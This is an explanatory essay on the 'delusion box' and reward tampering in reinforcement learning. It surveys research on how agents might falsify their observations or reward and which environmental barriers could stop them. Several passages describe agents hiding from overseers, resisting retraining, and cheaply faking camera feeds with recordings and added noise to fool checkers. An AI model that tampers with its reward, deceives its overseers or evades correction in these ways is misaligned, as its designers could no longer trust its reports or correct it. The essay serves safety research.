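# Whether a complex environment can stop an agent from tampering with its own reward or observations

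## The delusion box and what "impossible" could mean

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an artificial agent alter its own inputs before it receives them. Ring and Orseau (2011) introduced the term in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. It covers both a robot that blocks its own camera and a program that overwrites the file that stores its score. Designers steer many artificial agents through their inputs, above all through a numerical score, so an agent that can alter its inputs can get a high score without doing the task.

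Many demonstrations of the problem use toy worlds, small grids where the tampering device sits on one of the squares. A natural objection is that the real world is too complex for this, because an agent there would have to falsify a great deal at once and somebody would notice. The objection is hard to assess because "too complex" can refer to at least five different properties of a world, and people tend to switch between using "impossible" to mean "no course of action would do it" and "this agent won't do it".

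### The loop and the box

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical score. It models the system as an agent in a loop with its environment, meaning everything the agent's actions affect and everything its inputs come from. At each step the agent chooses an action, a, and the environment returns an observation, o. In Ring and Orseau's version, the observation includes the reward, a number r between 0 and 1, so o = (õ, r), where õ is whatever else the agent receives, such as a camera picture. The agent sees the world only through o, and it chooses actions to make the sum of future rewards large.

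The textbook loop assumes that the agent can change o only by changing the world. To get a picture of a clean floor, it has to clean the floor. Ring and Orseau drop that assumption. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces a true observation oᵉ, and a delusion box, which applies a function d to that observation and passes on the result:

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent writes d, the program that the box runs at each step, as part of its action. Each action is now a pair, a = (d, aᵉ), where aᵉ is the ordinary action that the inner environment carries out. At the start, d is the identity function, which changes nothing.

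The box can falsify observations in different ways, since d can be any program from observations to observations. If d turns every picture black, the agent can't see anything. If d replaces every observation with the same spotless floor and a reward of 1, the agent receives no information about the room. But d can also change only the reward, turning (õ, r) into (õ, 1). Ring and Orseau compare an agent that does this with a human drug user, and point out that the agent, unlike the human, keeps its ability to reason and keeps receiving information from the world. They argue that three of the four kinds of agent they study would use the box, including the reinforcement learner.

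Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats the delusion box as a formal version of wireheading. The term goes back to experiments in the 1950s on rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire running to the pleasure centres of their brains.

### Two assumptions

Whether a complex environment can prevent tampering depends on two assumptions in the definition. One is that the agent already has the box, without having to build it, spend resources on it or give up any useful action to run it, because d and aᵉ are separate parts of each action. A learning agent doesn't know at first that its actions divide this way, but Ring and Orseau assume it has already explored enough to assign a delusion box as high a probability as their argument requires.

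The other assumption is that the inner environment cannot read d. Ring and Orseau adopt it for simplicity, and to emphasise how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. But it also means that nothing in the inner environment can respond to the program in the box, whether by objecting, repairing the damage or switching it off. In contrast, if a real robot taped a photograph over its lens, anyone walking past could see the tape.

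Later work often keeps the first assumption. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised reinforcement learners, includes a grid where an agent that steps on a special tile can modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number that JavaScript handles safely, roughly 10¹⁶. Such an experiment can test what an agent does with a delusion box, but it provides little evidence about whether a realistic world would contain one.

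*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof that the best policy tampers at once, but the proof assumes that a tampering action is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward. The reward depends on observations, and the true state of the world is hidden. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and honest actions yield at most b, which is less than 1. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. Tampering forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), while acting honestly once and doing as well as possible afterwards is worth at most b + γ/(1 − γ). Tampering at once is therefore better by at least 1 − b. With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.8, tampering is worth 10, and one honest step followed by tampering is worth at most 9.8.

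That calculation doesn't depend on the size of the world, so the gap is 0.2 whether the world has ten states or ten billion. For an agent that maximises observed reward, complexity can therefore help only by making one of the three premises false or by keeping the agent from finding the best policy.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests that a complex world would probably supply a delusion box by itself. It proposes building environments in which the box is a natural part of the dynamics rather than an addition. For example, in a sufficiently rich physics simulation, an agent could likely alter the light waves around it and so distort its own perceptions. This is a conjecture, made in one sentence of a list of possible experiments, with no result to support it. A grid world has no light, so a programmer who wants tampering has to add a tile for it,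 whereas a simulator that models light properly already allows for mirrors, screens and lens caps.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar setup that uses solid objects instead of light. An agent collects apples in a simulated three-dimensional world with no protected reward channel. The reward exists only as the distance along one axis between two blocks in the same room as the apples. Pushing one block corrupts the stored number temporarily, while pushing the other, whose original position is the reference point for the measurement, corrupts it permanently. The designers did not program a separate "tamper" action. An agent that learned from the immediate reward ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. The experiment shows that ordinary physics can provide a delusion box, but because the blocks stood in the open, it doesn't show how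 hard a careful designer could make one to reach.

### One robot and several ways to cheat

This section adds details to the fictional office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use as their running example. The robot has a camera, and a reward program counts the pieces of litter in each picture. The program returns a reward of 1 if it finds none and a lower reward the more it finds. The designers want a clean office, but the reward depends only on the litter in the picture.

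Suppose the robot parks itself facing a bare wall. The picture is accurate and the count is correct, but the rule is bad because it never required the robot to look at the floor. This is ordinary reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Tampering is one kind of reward hacking, but facing the wall isn't tampering.

If the robot tapes a photograph of a spotless floor over its lens, that is observation tampering, because the reward program still runs as written but receives false input. The robot might instead commit reward tampering by editing the program so that it always returns 1, or by writing a 1 into the memory where the result goes. It could then leave the camera alone and the litter in view.

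Reward tampering is improper influence on the process that produces the reward. That process includes the sensors that feed the reward program, so the photograph falls under it too. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly divide reward tampering into tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input, and they identify the second with Ring and Orseau's delusion box problem. (Strictly, the formal box can do both jobs, since the reward is part of the observation that passes through it.)

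The line between a bad rule and a false input is less sharp than the photograph example suggests. When a robot turns its head, it changes the relation between the floor and the camera image, and every designer allows for that. A camera with a photograph in front of its lens still shows whatever is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by the features that matter for the task. Here, the robot tampers if it pushes the relation between litter on the floor and litter in the image outside the range the designer intended. But the designer may not have considered every case, so hiding litter under a rug might or might not count as tampering. Kumar and colleagues admit that tampering "can be tricky to define precisely, despite clear intuitions in specific cases."

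Usage in the field is correspondingly loose. Africa and Ting reserve "wireheading" for manipulation of the measurement process, yet they classify a well-known robot gripper as plain reward hacking, even though it placed itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, limits the word to direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacks into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments, but acknowledges that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. Such distinctions are useful in practice because the remedies differ. A better rule would stop the robot from staring at the wall, but rewording the rule can't protect the machine that computes it from tampering.

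### Who has to be fooled

"Somebody would notice" doesn't specify who. The "checker" is whoever or whatever would have to notice the fake. The office has four candidates, and what counts as a successful fake differs greatly between them.

The reward program receives one picture per step. To get a reward of 1, the robot needs a picture in which the program finds no litter, even if it wouldn't convince a person. The building, however complex, affects the reward only through that picture.

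A human overseer can ask for another angle, come back on a different day or look under the rug. But an overseer has limited time and often sees the work through equipment that the agent can affect. The gripper, for example, only had to fool a viewer watching through one camera. Overseers are also part of the environment, so the agent can influence them. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot might hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess.

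Outside parties who have no role in the scoring still face the consequences, such as the tenants who work in the dirty office or the bank that deals with a firm whose books are wrong. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and subtly changes the function that computes net profit. Selling everything for cash would provide an independent check, since a firm that believes it owns $1 million but can raise only $10 has a corrupted profit figure. But doing this regularly is too expensive, so in their story the firm loses a great deal before anyone finds out.

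If tampering has to last, outside parties may be the hardest check to pass. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. This is somewhat reassuring if the agent is a floor cleaner, but much less so if it is able to attempt to gain that control.

A plain reinforcement learner doesn't have to deceive itself to get reward from a faked observation. Its internal model may represent the photograph as a photograph and the floor as filthy, and it still receives the reward. This changes if the designer computes the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, give the example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes. If it updates its beliefs sensibly, this does not lead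 it to believe that the dirt has gone. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, favours goals of this kind and notes that they need an accurate model of the environment. Everything the agent remembers about the room is then evidence against the faked observation. But beliefs are also stored in memory, and Majha and colleagues point out that a robot able to inspect and modify its own memory could edit the stored belief or replace the routine that updates it.

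If the robot steers using the same camera that feeds the reward program, putting a photograph over the lens also blinds the robot. Everitt and colleagues observe that this partly restrains tampering. The restraint disappears if the reward program has its own camera, because the robot can cover that camera and still find its way around.

### What "complex" can mean

An office floor of 100 tiles, each either clean or littered, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. One photograph of a clean floor satisfies the reward program in all of them, so the number of states does not stop the robot from tampering with its observations.

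The same floor is simple by another measure. Theorists often equate the complexity of a world with the length of the shortest program that generates its observations, and a few lines of code are enough to give this floor's rules. AIXI, the idealised agent on which Ring and Orseau model theirs, gives each candidate program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A world that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Description length greatly affects what an agent expects and how easily it predicts its inputs, but it has little to do with whether a robot can use adhesive tape to tamper with its observations.

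Adding a scale under the rubbish bin and a dust meter in the air duct changes the situation, because both give evidence about the same fact as the camera and a photograph over the lens affects neither. The added sensors are independent of the camera with respect to that trick. Whether sensors are independent depends on the kind of tampering, so two cameras that share a cable count as one sensor if the agent can tamper with the cable.

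The computation needed to simulate a scene depends on how much detail the checker can test, which can be far less than the scene contains. A still photograph is enough to fake an empty floor, but to fake a corridor with people walking through it, an agent would have to compute a moving scene, at least if the checker compares one picture with the next.

Finally, a system can be complex because it has many parts that can fail. A lens, a cable, a driver, a counting program and a file all sit between the floor and the score. This kind of complexity helps the tamperer, as Amodei and colleagues argue by analogy with software bugs, and it tends to grow along with the kinds that might hinder tampering. For example, adding a dust meter gives the office another independent sensor, but also another cable that can fail.

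### Five barriers

Tampering could fail to happen in five ways.

- *Out of reach.* No sequence of actions open to the agent changes the input. The reward program runs on a sealed machine across town, it has its own camera behind glass, and the robot has wheels and a brush.
- *Always detected.* The agent can falsify the input, but every way of doing so leaves a trace that some checker reads in time to cancel the gain. "Every" is a strong word here. One unwatched method is enough to break the barrier.
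- *Unaffordable.* A good enough fake exists, and it costs more computation, material or time than the agent has.
- *Undiscovered.* The agent could afford the fake and never hits on it. Majha and colleagues saw this in grids between 7 and 20 squares wide, where agents with limited computing power did not always identify the opportunity. When the planner looked far enough ahead, they took it consistently.
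- *Unrewarding.* The agent could tamper and its model may even represent how, but by the standard it actually optimises there is nothing to gain.

Tampering is impossible if the reward channel is out of reach or if tampering is always detected, because no amount of skill or luck would let an agent succeed. It is difficult if it takes too many resources, hasn't been discovered or is unrewarding, because a successful course of action exists but something about the agent keeps it from taking that course. Africa and Ting's premises help distinguish these cases. If the reward channel is out of reach, the premise that the tampering action is available fails. Reliable detection removes the premise that tampering yields the maximum reward, and a large enough resource requirement may do the same. If the agent hasn't discovered the opportunity, all the premises still hold, because the proof concerns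 the best policy, which the agent hasn't found.

The distinction matters most when agents improve. Kumar and colleagues expect a more capable agent to find tampering more easily and recognise its value more readily, which weakens both the "unaffordable" and "undiscovered" barriers. They add that if a single high-level action sets off a long chain of low-level ones, elaborate tampering may be one choice away from normal work, which shortens the search. "Unrewarding" is less obviously a difficulty of this kind, because greater ability doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to tamper. It still counts as one because the environment allows tampering and only the agent's objective prevents it, so the barrier disappears if someone changes the objective or gets it slightly wrong.

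Researchers disagree about whether the two impossibilities ever hold in real systems. Kumar and colleagues think that in many current uses of reinforcement learning, physical or software isolation prevents the agent from influencing its feedback. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will work indefinitely as agents grow more capable, and would prefer to remove the incentive to tamper. The following sections discuss the barriers one by one, starting with the incentive, because the other four would be unnecessary if the agent had nothing to gain from tampering.

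## How complexity changes the incentive to tamper

An agent's potential gain from tampering depends on what it maximises. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way. Each considers all the programs that could be producing its inputs, weights them by their prior plausibility, and picks the action with the highest expected total utility. The agents differ only in what counts as utility and in how heavily they weight future steps. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and the support for them "arguments" because much of the reasoning is less rigorous than a theorem with a proof.

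Still, the arguments are short enough to check by hand. In two of them, the agent uses a delusion box once the probability it assigns to the box existing passes a threshold. The calculations below take that probability as given, since how an agent arrives at it is a question about learning.

### The agent that seeks reward

Let P be the agent's probability that its world contains a box, and let r̄ be the average reward per step that it expects from honest work in such a world. If the agent tries to use the box, it expects at least P, because a box pays 1 per step if it exists and a failed attempt earns nothing at worst. If it works honestly, it expects at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), because Ring and Orseau generously let honest work earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

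P > Pr̄ + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

Suppose the office-cleaning robot earns an average reward of 0.9 in a bare room. It will use the box once it is about 91% sure that one exists. If the room fills up with furniture, cables and people, and the average drops to 0.5, the threshold drops to 67%. At an average of 0.1, it is 53%. So when complexity lowers the reward for honest work, the robot will tamper at a lower level of confidence, which is the opposite of what the objection from complexity predicts.

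These figures are upper limits, since the argument shows only that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. If honest work yields r̄ with or without the box, and a failed attempt still yields nothing, the condition becomes P > r̄. The difference between the two versions is tiny for an easy job and large for a hard one.

| Average reward of honest work | Upper limit on the threshold | Threshold if honest work pays the same in every world |
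|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Complexity could also reduce the reward from tampering. If the box yields only f per step instead of 1, the same derivation gives P > 1/(1 + f − r̄), so the threshold depends on how much more reward the agent gets from the box than from the work. With f = 0.8 and r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.77. If the box yields no more than the work, the agent has no reason to tamper at any probability, by this argument. A complex world therefore discourages this agent from tampering only if it lowers the reward from the box more than the reward from the work. It can't do that in the original model, because the box writes a 1 in place of the reward.

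*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar case about trained systems, describing tampering as the rational choice for an agent that maximises reward. It also describes a simpler agent that only associates high reward with doing what people ask. The thresholds don't apply to this simpler agent, because it never compares the expected totals. Which of the two a trained system resembles is an empirical question.

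A reward-seeking agent also still has reason to care about the rest of the world after it tampers. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their simplified case, the agent either keeps its code or turns into a "simpleton" that repeats one action and gets a reward of 0. The agent can set its own reward to 1 at every step as long as its code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. The box only needs to change the reward, so the agent can leave its other observations accurate and keep watching for threats. A complex office has more threats than a bare room, such as cleaners who unplug things, software updates, and a manager who might take the machine apart. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly concludes that the prospect of tampering later would give an agent reasons to protect itself and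 deceive people now.

### The agent that seeks a goal

The goal-seeking agent can get a utility of 1 only once, when its observations satisfy some test. Each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the robot's goal is to receive ten clean pictures in a row. It can forge them in ten steps, or it can clean for ten steps and then take the ten pictures, for a total of 20 steps.

Forging is worth at least P × 2⁻¹⁰, and the honest plan is worth 2⁻²⁰. The robot therefore forges the pictures once P exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001. In general, the threshold is 2^(f − h), where f is the length of the forged string and h is the length of the honest plan. If a messier office adds ten cleaning steps to the honest plan, the threshold drops to 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

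The numbers are very small because each step of delay halves the value. If each step reduced the value by only 1%, the threshold in the first example would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A longer honest plan would still lower the threshold under any discount that favours early success.

A designer might respond by asking for more evidence, say 20 clean pictures instead of ten. This doesn't help by itself, because the honest plan has to produce those pictures too. The forged string grows to 20 and the honest plan to 30, and the difference is still ten. More evidence raises the threshold only if an honest worker can gather it while doing the cleaning, so that it adds little or nothing to the length of the plan. (The calculation also assumes that forging a picture takes no longer than receiving a real one.)

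Unlike the reward-seeker, this agent has to replace its actual observations to cheat, which leaves it blind. Ring and Orseau think that if the environment can damage its code, the agent might first look for a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. Or it might pursue the real goal, unless that is dangerous.

### Predicting the world and learning about it

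A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, and complexity directly lowers its score. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining prior weight, so a good predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ errors before it has learned its environment, where ρ is the prior weight it gave to that environment.

Suppose the exact office has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰. The agent then needs about 20 errors to conclude that it has a box and about 1,000 to learn the office. Once it is confident that it has a box, it can program an endless run of black pictures and predict every one of them. If the office took ten times as long to describe, the agent would make about 10,000 errors observing it honestly, but the black pictures would be as easy to predict as before.

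The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the reverse objective. It tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its own prior, which means ruling out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant future step. Pictures it programs itself can't rule out any world that has a box in it. In the example, the weight of the surviving worlds stays at or above 2⁻²⁰ while the agent watches its own output, but real observations could reduce it towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent therefore loses more by blocking its view when the office is more complex.

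The claim is only that an ideal agent, which already knows the true environment, won't use the box *consistently*. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states two conditions: the agent must be unable to predict the environment, and the box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. The second condition is needed because a box that could generate observations this way, for example by flipping a coin, could supply unpredictable ones forever.

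Unpredictable input isn't necessarily informative. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes agents that seek entropy, meaning observations they can't predict, from agents that seek information, meaning observations that change their beliefs about which world they are in. Noise distracts the entropy-seekers. *AIXIjs* demonstrates this by putting a tile that emits random observations next to the agent's starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while an information-seeking agent ignored it. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter developed the information-seeking version in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) and showed that it doesn't treat noise as information. So for these agents, complexity discourages delusion only if it consists of structure they can learn.

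Another experiment in *AIXIjs* shows that the information-seeking agent can run out of things to learn when a world is too simple. The agent explored about 99% of a grid in 200 steps when its model tracked every tile separately, but averaged 77% when the only unknown in its model was the location of a reward dispenser. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and it wandered at random. An agent in that position has no reason to either use or avoid a delusion box.

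Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. That seems to sacrifice a lot to avoid one failure, since such an agent has no interest in tasks such as cleaning. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also warns that agents that benefit from information will tend to collect it even when others consider it secret.

### Valuing the floor instead of the picture

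The three agents that cheat all compute utility from their inputs. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes to compute it in two steps. First, the agent infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, choosing the program q that best combines a good fit with a short description:

λ(h) = the q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce it, and ρ(q) is larger for shorter programs. Second, the agent applies its utility function to the hidden states of that model. Since it can't be certain about those states, it takes an average over the possible state histories z, weighted by their probability:

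u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

If the robot's utility is 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it isn't, the sum equals the probability that the floor is clean, given everything the robot has seen and done. Putting a photograph over the lens doesn't raise that probability if the robot has just seen litter.

The paper quantifies this in one of its two examples. The environment contains a hidden bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 for each step on which it predicts the bit. It can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the remaining one, so its average is 3.5/4, or 0.875. It can also use the box to overwrite its own observation of the bit. If it keeps doing that, it has to guess, and its average falls to 0.5, so using the box lowers its utility.

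In the other example, three hidden bits cycle through seven patterns, with a 1% chance of a random disturbance at each step. These disturbances give the agent a reason to keep observing, because after 50 steps without looking, the chance that the cycle has run undisturbed is only about 61%. If the cycle were deterministic, the agent could learn it once and never need to look again. According to the paper, continued observation has no value in a deterministic world once the agent has an accurate model. People dropping litter at odd hours therefore give a model-based robot a reason to keep its lens clear, but the same unpredictability would push a prediction-seeking agent towards the box.

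*Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges limits to its proposal. It demonstrates the idea in two small worlds and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. Its result that an agent won't rewrite its own utility function holds only under certain conditions, including that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. The designer also has to write the goal before the model exists, so the agent must later match a description such as "the floor is clean" to something in its learned model, and there may be no match or several. A designer can avoid this problem in chess by supplying the model in advance, but the physical world, where people would most want to use the method, is too complex for that.

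Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if an agent represents the world in a form its designers can't read, as a neural network does, it may be very hard to write a utility function over those representations. They suggest that the agent learn the utility function from the reward instead. If it does this naively, it values each action just as an ordinary reward-seeker would, so it has the same incentive to tamper. To prevent this, they allow the agent to take only actions for which the reward it predicts the sensor will report matches the reward it predicts an honest judge would give, based on its current beliefs about the true utility function.

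For example, a chess program might receive a reward of −1, 0 or 1 without yet knowing which positions win. It estimates a one in three chance that an honest judge would award 1 for a given position. If it rigs the sensor to report 1, it predicts a 1 with certainty. The constraint requires these predictions to match, so it rules out rigging the sensor without anyone having to list forbidden actions. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the agent maximises the expected utility of the state rather than the reported reward.

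The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. To show that the agent also learns the right utility function, the proof assumes that the sensor is accurate unless the agent deliberately corrupts it. A loose cable would violate this assumption. The two predictions must also agree exactly in every honest state, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build them robustly. If the agent predicts its world badly, the two could disagree about honest actions, and the constraint would forbid those too.

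### Removing the path from action to reward

Everitt and colleagues analyze the incentive more generally, using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose nodes represent the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant quantities, and whose arrows show what can affect what. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Influencing a quantity can therefore be an instrumental goal only if that quantity lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a path doesn't establish that the incentive exists, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

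For the robot with the photograph, the path runs from the action to the relation between litter and image, then to the image, then to the reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this kind of path with a small grid where the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. A special tile sticks a picture of a diamond onto part of the agent's lens. The agent would get the most reward by visiting that tile until all four squares show a fake diamond, then walking to the goal area without any real diamonds.

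One proposed remedy for tampering with the input is to base the reward on the entire history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. This works in theory, but writing such a function requires already knowing the policy, which becomes less realistic as the world gets more complex. Hibbard's remedy is to feed the reward function the agent's beliefs instead of its raw observations.

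In the belief-based design, the agent might also influence the predictive model that produces its beliefs. Suppose one model encodes 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model encodes the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that accounts for such changes when planning may have a reason to preserve its current model and so resist retraining. This is a problem in a complex world, where the model will need correction. Everitt and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will guide all its future actions.

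Similar reasoning applies to tampering with the reward function. In another version of the grid, the program initially rewards rocks by mistake. A visit to the user corrects it, and a pair of tiles lets the agent change the settings itself. Different designs lead to different results:

- An ordinary reward-seeker sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its *current* reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, leaves the tiles alone. But it also avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
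- An agent that uses its current reward function and ignores the effect of future changes neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.
- An agent that treats the user's instructions as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function goes to the user to find out what to collect, provided it knows that the user is trustworthy.

The last design leaves an incentive to obtain more information, which could include interrogating the user by force. (Decoupled feedback, which people give on actions or states that can't influence it, is a further option and belongs with the question of how to learn from corrupt rewards.)

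None of these arguments depends on how many states the world has, so Everitt and colleagues describe their principles as robust to any increase in the agent's capability, as far as tampering is concerned. But the arguments do depend on which arrows are missing, and a complex world can add arrows. One assumption is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A programmer can guarantee this in a grid world. If other people or machines can inspect the code, however, the agent may have a reason to alter it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues accept that such assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and they leave turning the principles into practical algorithms to future work.

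### When the model is wrong

Unlike the other designs, belief-based rewards keep the path in the diagram from the photograph through the image to the robot's beliefs, and from there to its reward. The photograph raises the reward unless the robot's beliefs are accurate enough for it to recognize the deception, and the robot forms those beliefs from the same observations that it can falsify.

Complexity makes it harder for the agent's model to be accurate. *AIXIjs* notes that a more complex environment makes a model harder to learn and also makes planning harder once the agent has the model. Hibbard thinks an inaccurate model would cause simpler disasters before it led to wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in more immediate danger from the pistol. This argument is reasonable for large errors, but it is less reassuring for a model that is good at nearly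 everything and wrong about one way of faking the evidence.

An agent that searches for the best plan is likely to find such errors. Suppose the robot compares a million plans, and its model has a one in a million chance of wrongly rating any given useless plan as the best. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one useless plan gets the top rating is about 63%. Real errors aren't independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but more options give a maximiser more chances to pick a plan because the model overrates it. Everitt and colleagues describe a related failure one step later, in which the agent's beliefs are fine but its reward function assigns the wrong reward to some of them, and the agent steers towards those beliefs.

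A model can learn to tell fake observations from real ones if the agent experiments. In Hibbard's examples, the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps, stops, and usually finds the hidden cycle where it would have been without the interruption. The shortest explanation is that something behind the observations kept going. The robot could run the same test by taping the photograph over its lens and then removing it. If the same litter reappears in the same places, a model with a persistent floor explains this more briefly than one in which the tape cleans the floor and removing it makes the floor dirty again. The agent in the diamond grid can also run this test, because it can clear the fake pictures from its lens.

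Suppose instead that the photograph was on the lens before the robot started learning, and nobody ever removes it. A model in which the floor is always clean fits every picture perfectly. So does a model in which the floor gets dirty behind a photograph, but that model takes 30 more bits to describe, so Hibbard's rule favours the false model by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. Everitt and colleagues state that, in general, training a model to predict observations gives it an incentive to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. A complex world can help, since a dirty floor may eventually show up in dust readings or complaints, provided those reach the agent.

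Theory also suggests that capable agents have decent models of their environments. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that an almost optimal and sufficiently general agent must know enough about its environment for an outsider to build an approximate model of it by querying the agent. The result extends an earlier theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything, which makes it more relevant to settings like an office. However, the proof assumes that the agent already performs almost optimally, which is difficult in a complex world, and it guarantees only an approximate model.

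Even a robot with a perfect model of its environment might tamper, because its goal could refer to the wrong part of that model. The model may contain one variable for litter on the floor and another for litter in the camera image. If the two always agreed while the designers were matching "clean" to the model, the data doesn't distinguish between them. A robot whose goal referred to the image would tape a photograph of a clean floor over its lens, even though its model correctly distinguished the photograph from the floor.

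## How much of the world a false observation must imitate

An agent that has a reason to falsify its input still has to produce the false input, but it only has to copy the details of the world that a checker tests. These can range from a single number to everything physicists can measure. A false input can therefore take less computation than a fully detailed copy of a realistic world, which might need more than any agent has.

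### The shortest program that fakes a reward

A single input, like a world, has a description length. For a string of symbols x, this is the Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. Switching programming languages changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another.

A string of a million ones has a short description, because a short program can print it in a loop, but a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has none. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ strings of n bits has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

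A stream of maximum rewards is like the row of ones. The Python program "while True: print(1)" produces it for as long as the computer runs. The program has 20 characters, or 160 bits, and a more compact language could express it in a few bits. It contains no information about the office, so it would be just as short if the robot had to clean a whole city.

Faking a picture takes more, but the robot doesn't have to reproduce the exact picture that an honest robot would have received. Any picture that passes will do. That puts a ceiling on the description length of the simplest fake. Imagine a program that goes through all possible pictures in numerical order, tests each one on a copy of the checker, and outputs the first one that passes. Its length is the length of the checker plus a short loop, so

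K(simplest fake) ≤ K(checker) + c,

where c is the length of the loop. The complexity of the world doesn't appear in this inequality. If a simple program does the checking, a short description of a successful fake exists however complicated the office is.

Description length ignores running time, though, and this search could take longer than the age of the universe. A picture of 640 by 480 pixels with 8 bits per pixel has 2,457,600 bits, so there are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶⁰⁰ possible pictures to try. The search might end at once against the office's reward program, because the first picture in numerical order is completely black and contains no litter to count. A human overseer would reject that picture, and nobody has a copy of the overseer to run the search on.

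### Recordings

The same camera, at 30 pictures per second, delivers 640 × 480 × 8 × 30 = 73,728,000 bits per second. If the reward is an 8-bit number that arrives with each picture, it takes up 240 bits per second, about 300,000 times less. Computing the whole picture stream from scratch would therefore be a much bigger job for an agent than writing only the reward.

The robot can avoid most of that work by using a recording. To freeze the picture, it stores one frame of about 307 kilobytes and sends it repeatedly. A ten-minute recording of a clean office takes 5.5 gigabytes uncompressed, which fits on a cheap memory card. Neither method requires much computing, because the real office produced every shadow and reflection at the time of recording.

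A frozen picture fails as soon as the checker notices that the wall clock has stopped. A ten-minute loop fails if the checker compares new pictures with stored ones, because the loop's pictures repeat exactly every ten minutes. Real camera sensors add random noise, so two real pictures almost never match in every pixel. The robot can fix this by adding fresh noise to the loop. If the noise affects only the last bit of each pixel, the robot needs about 9 million random bits per second, which an ordinary random number generator can supply.

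The raw size of an input is a poor guide to how hard it is to fake. Noise is the least compressible part of the camera feed, but it is also the easiest part to forge, because the checker has no expected noise to compare it against.

### When the checker can look again

If the overseer can steer the camera, a single recording no longer works, because it shows the same thing whatever the overseer does. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences of six actions, and the robot needs a suitable picture ready for each.

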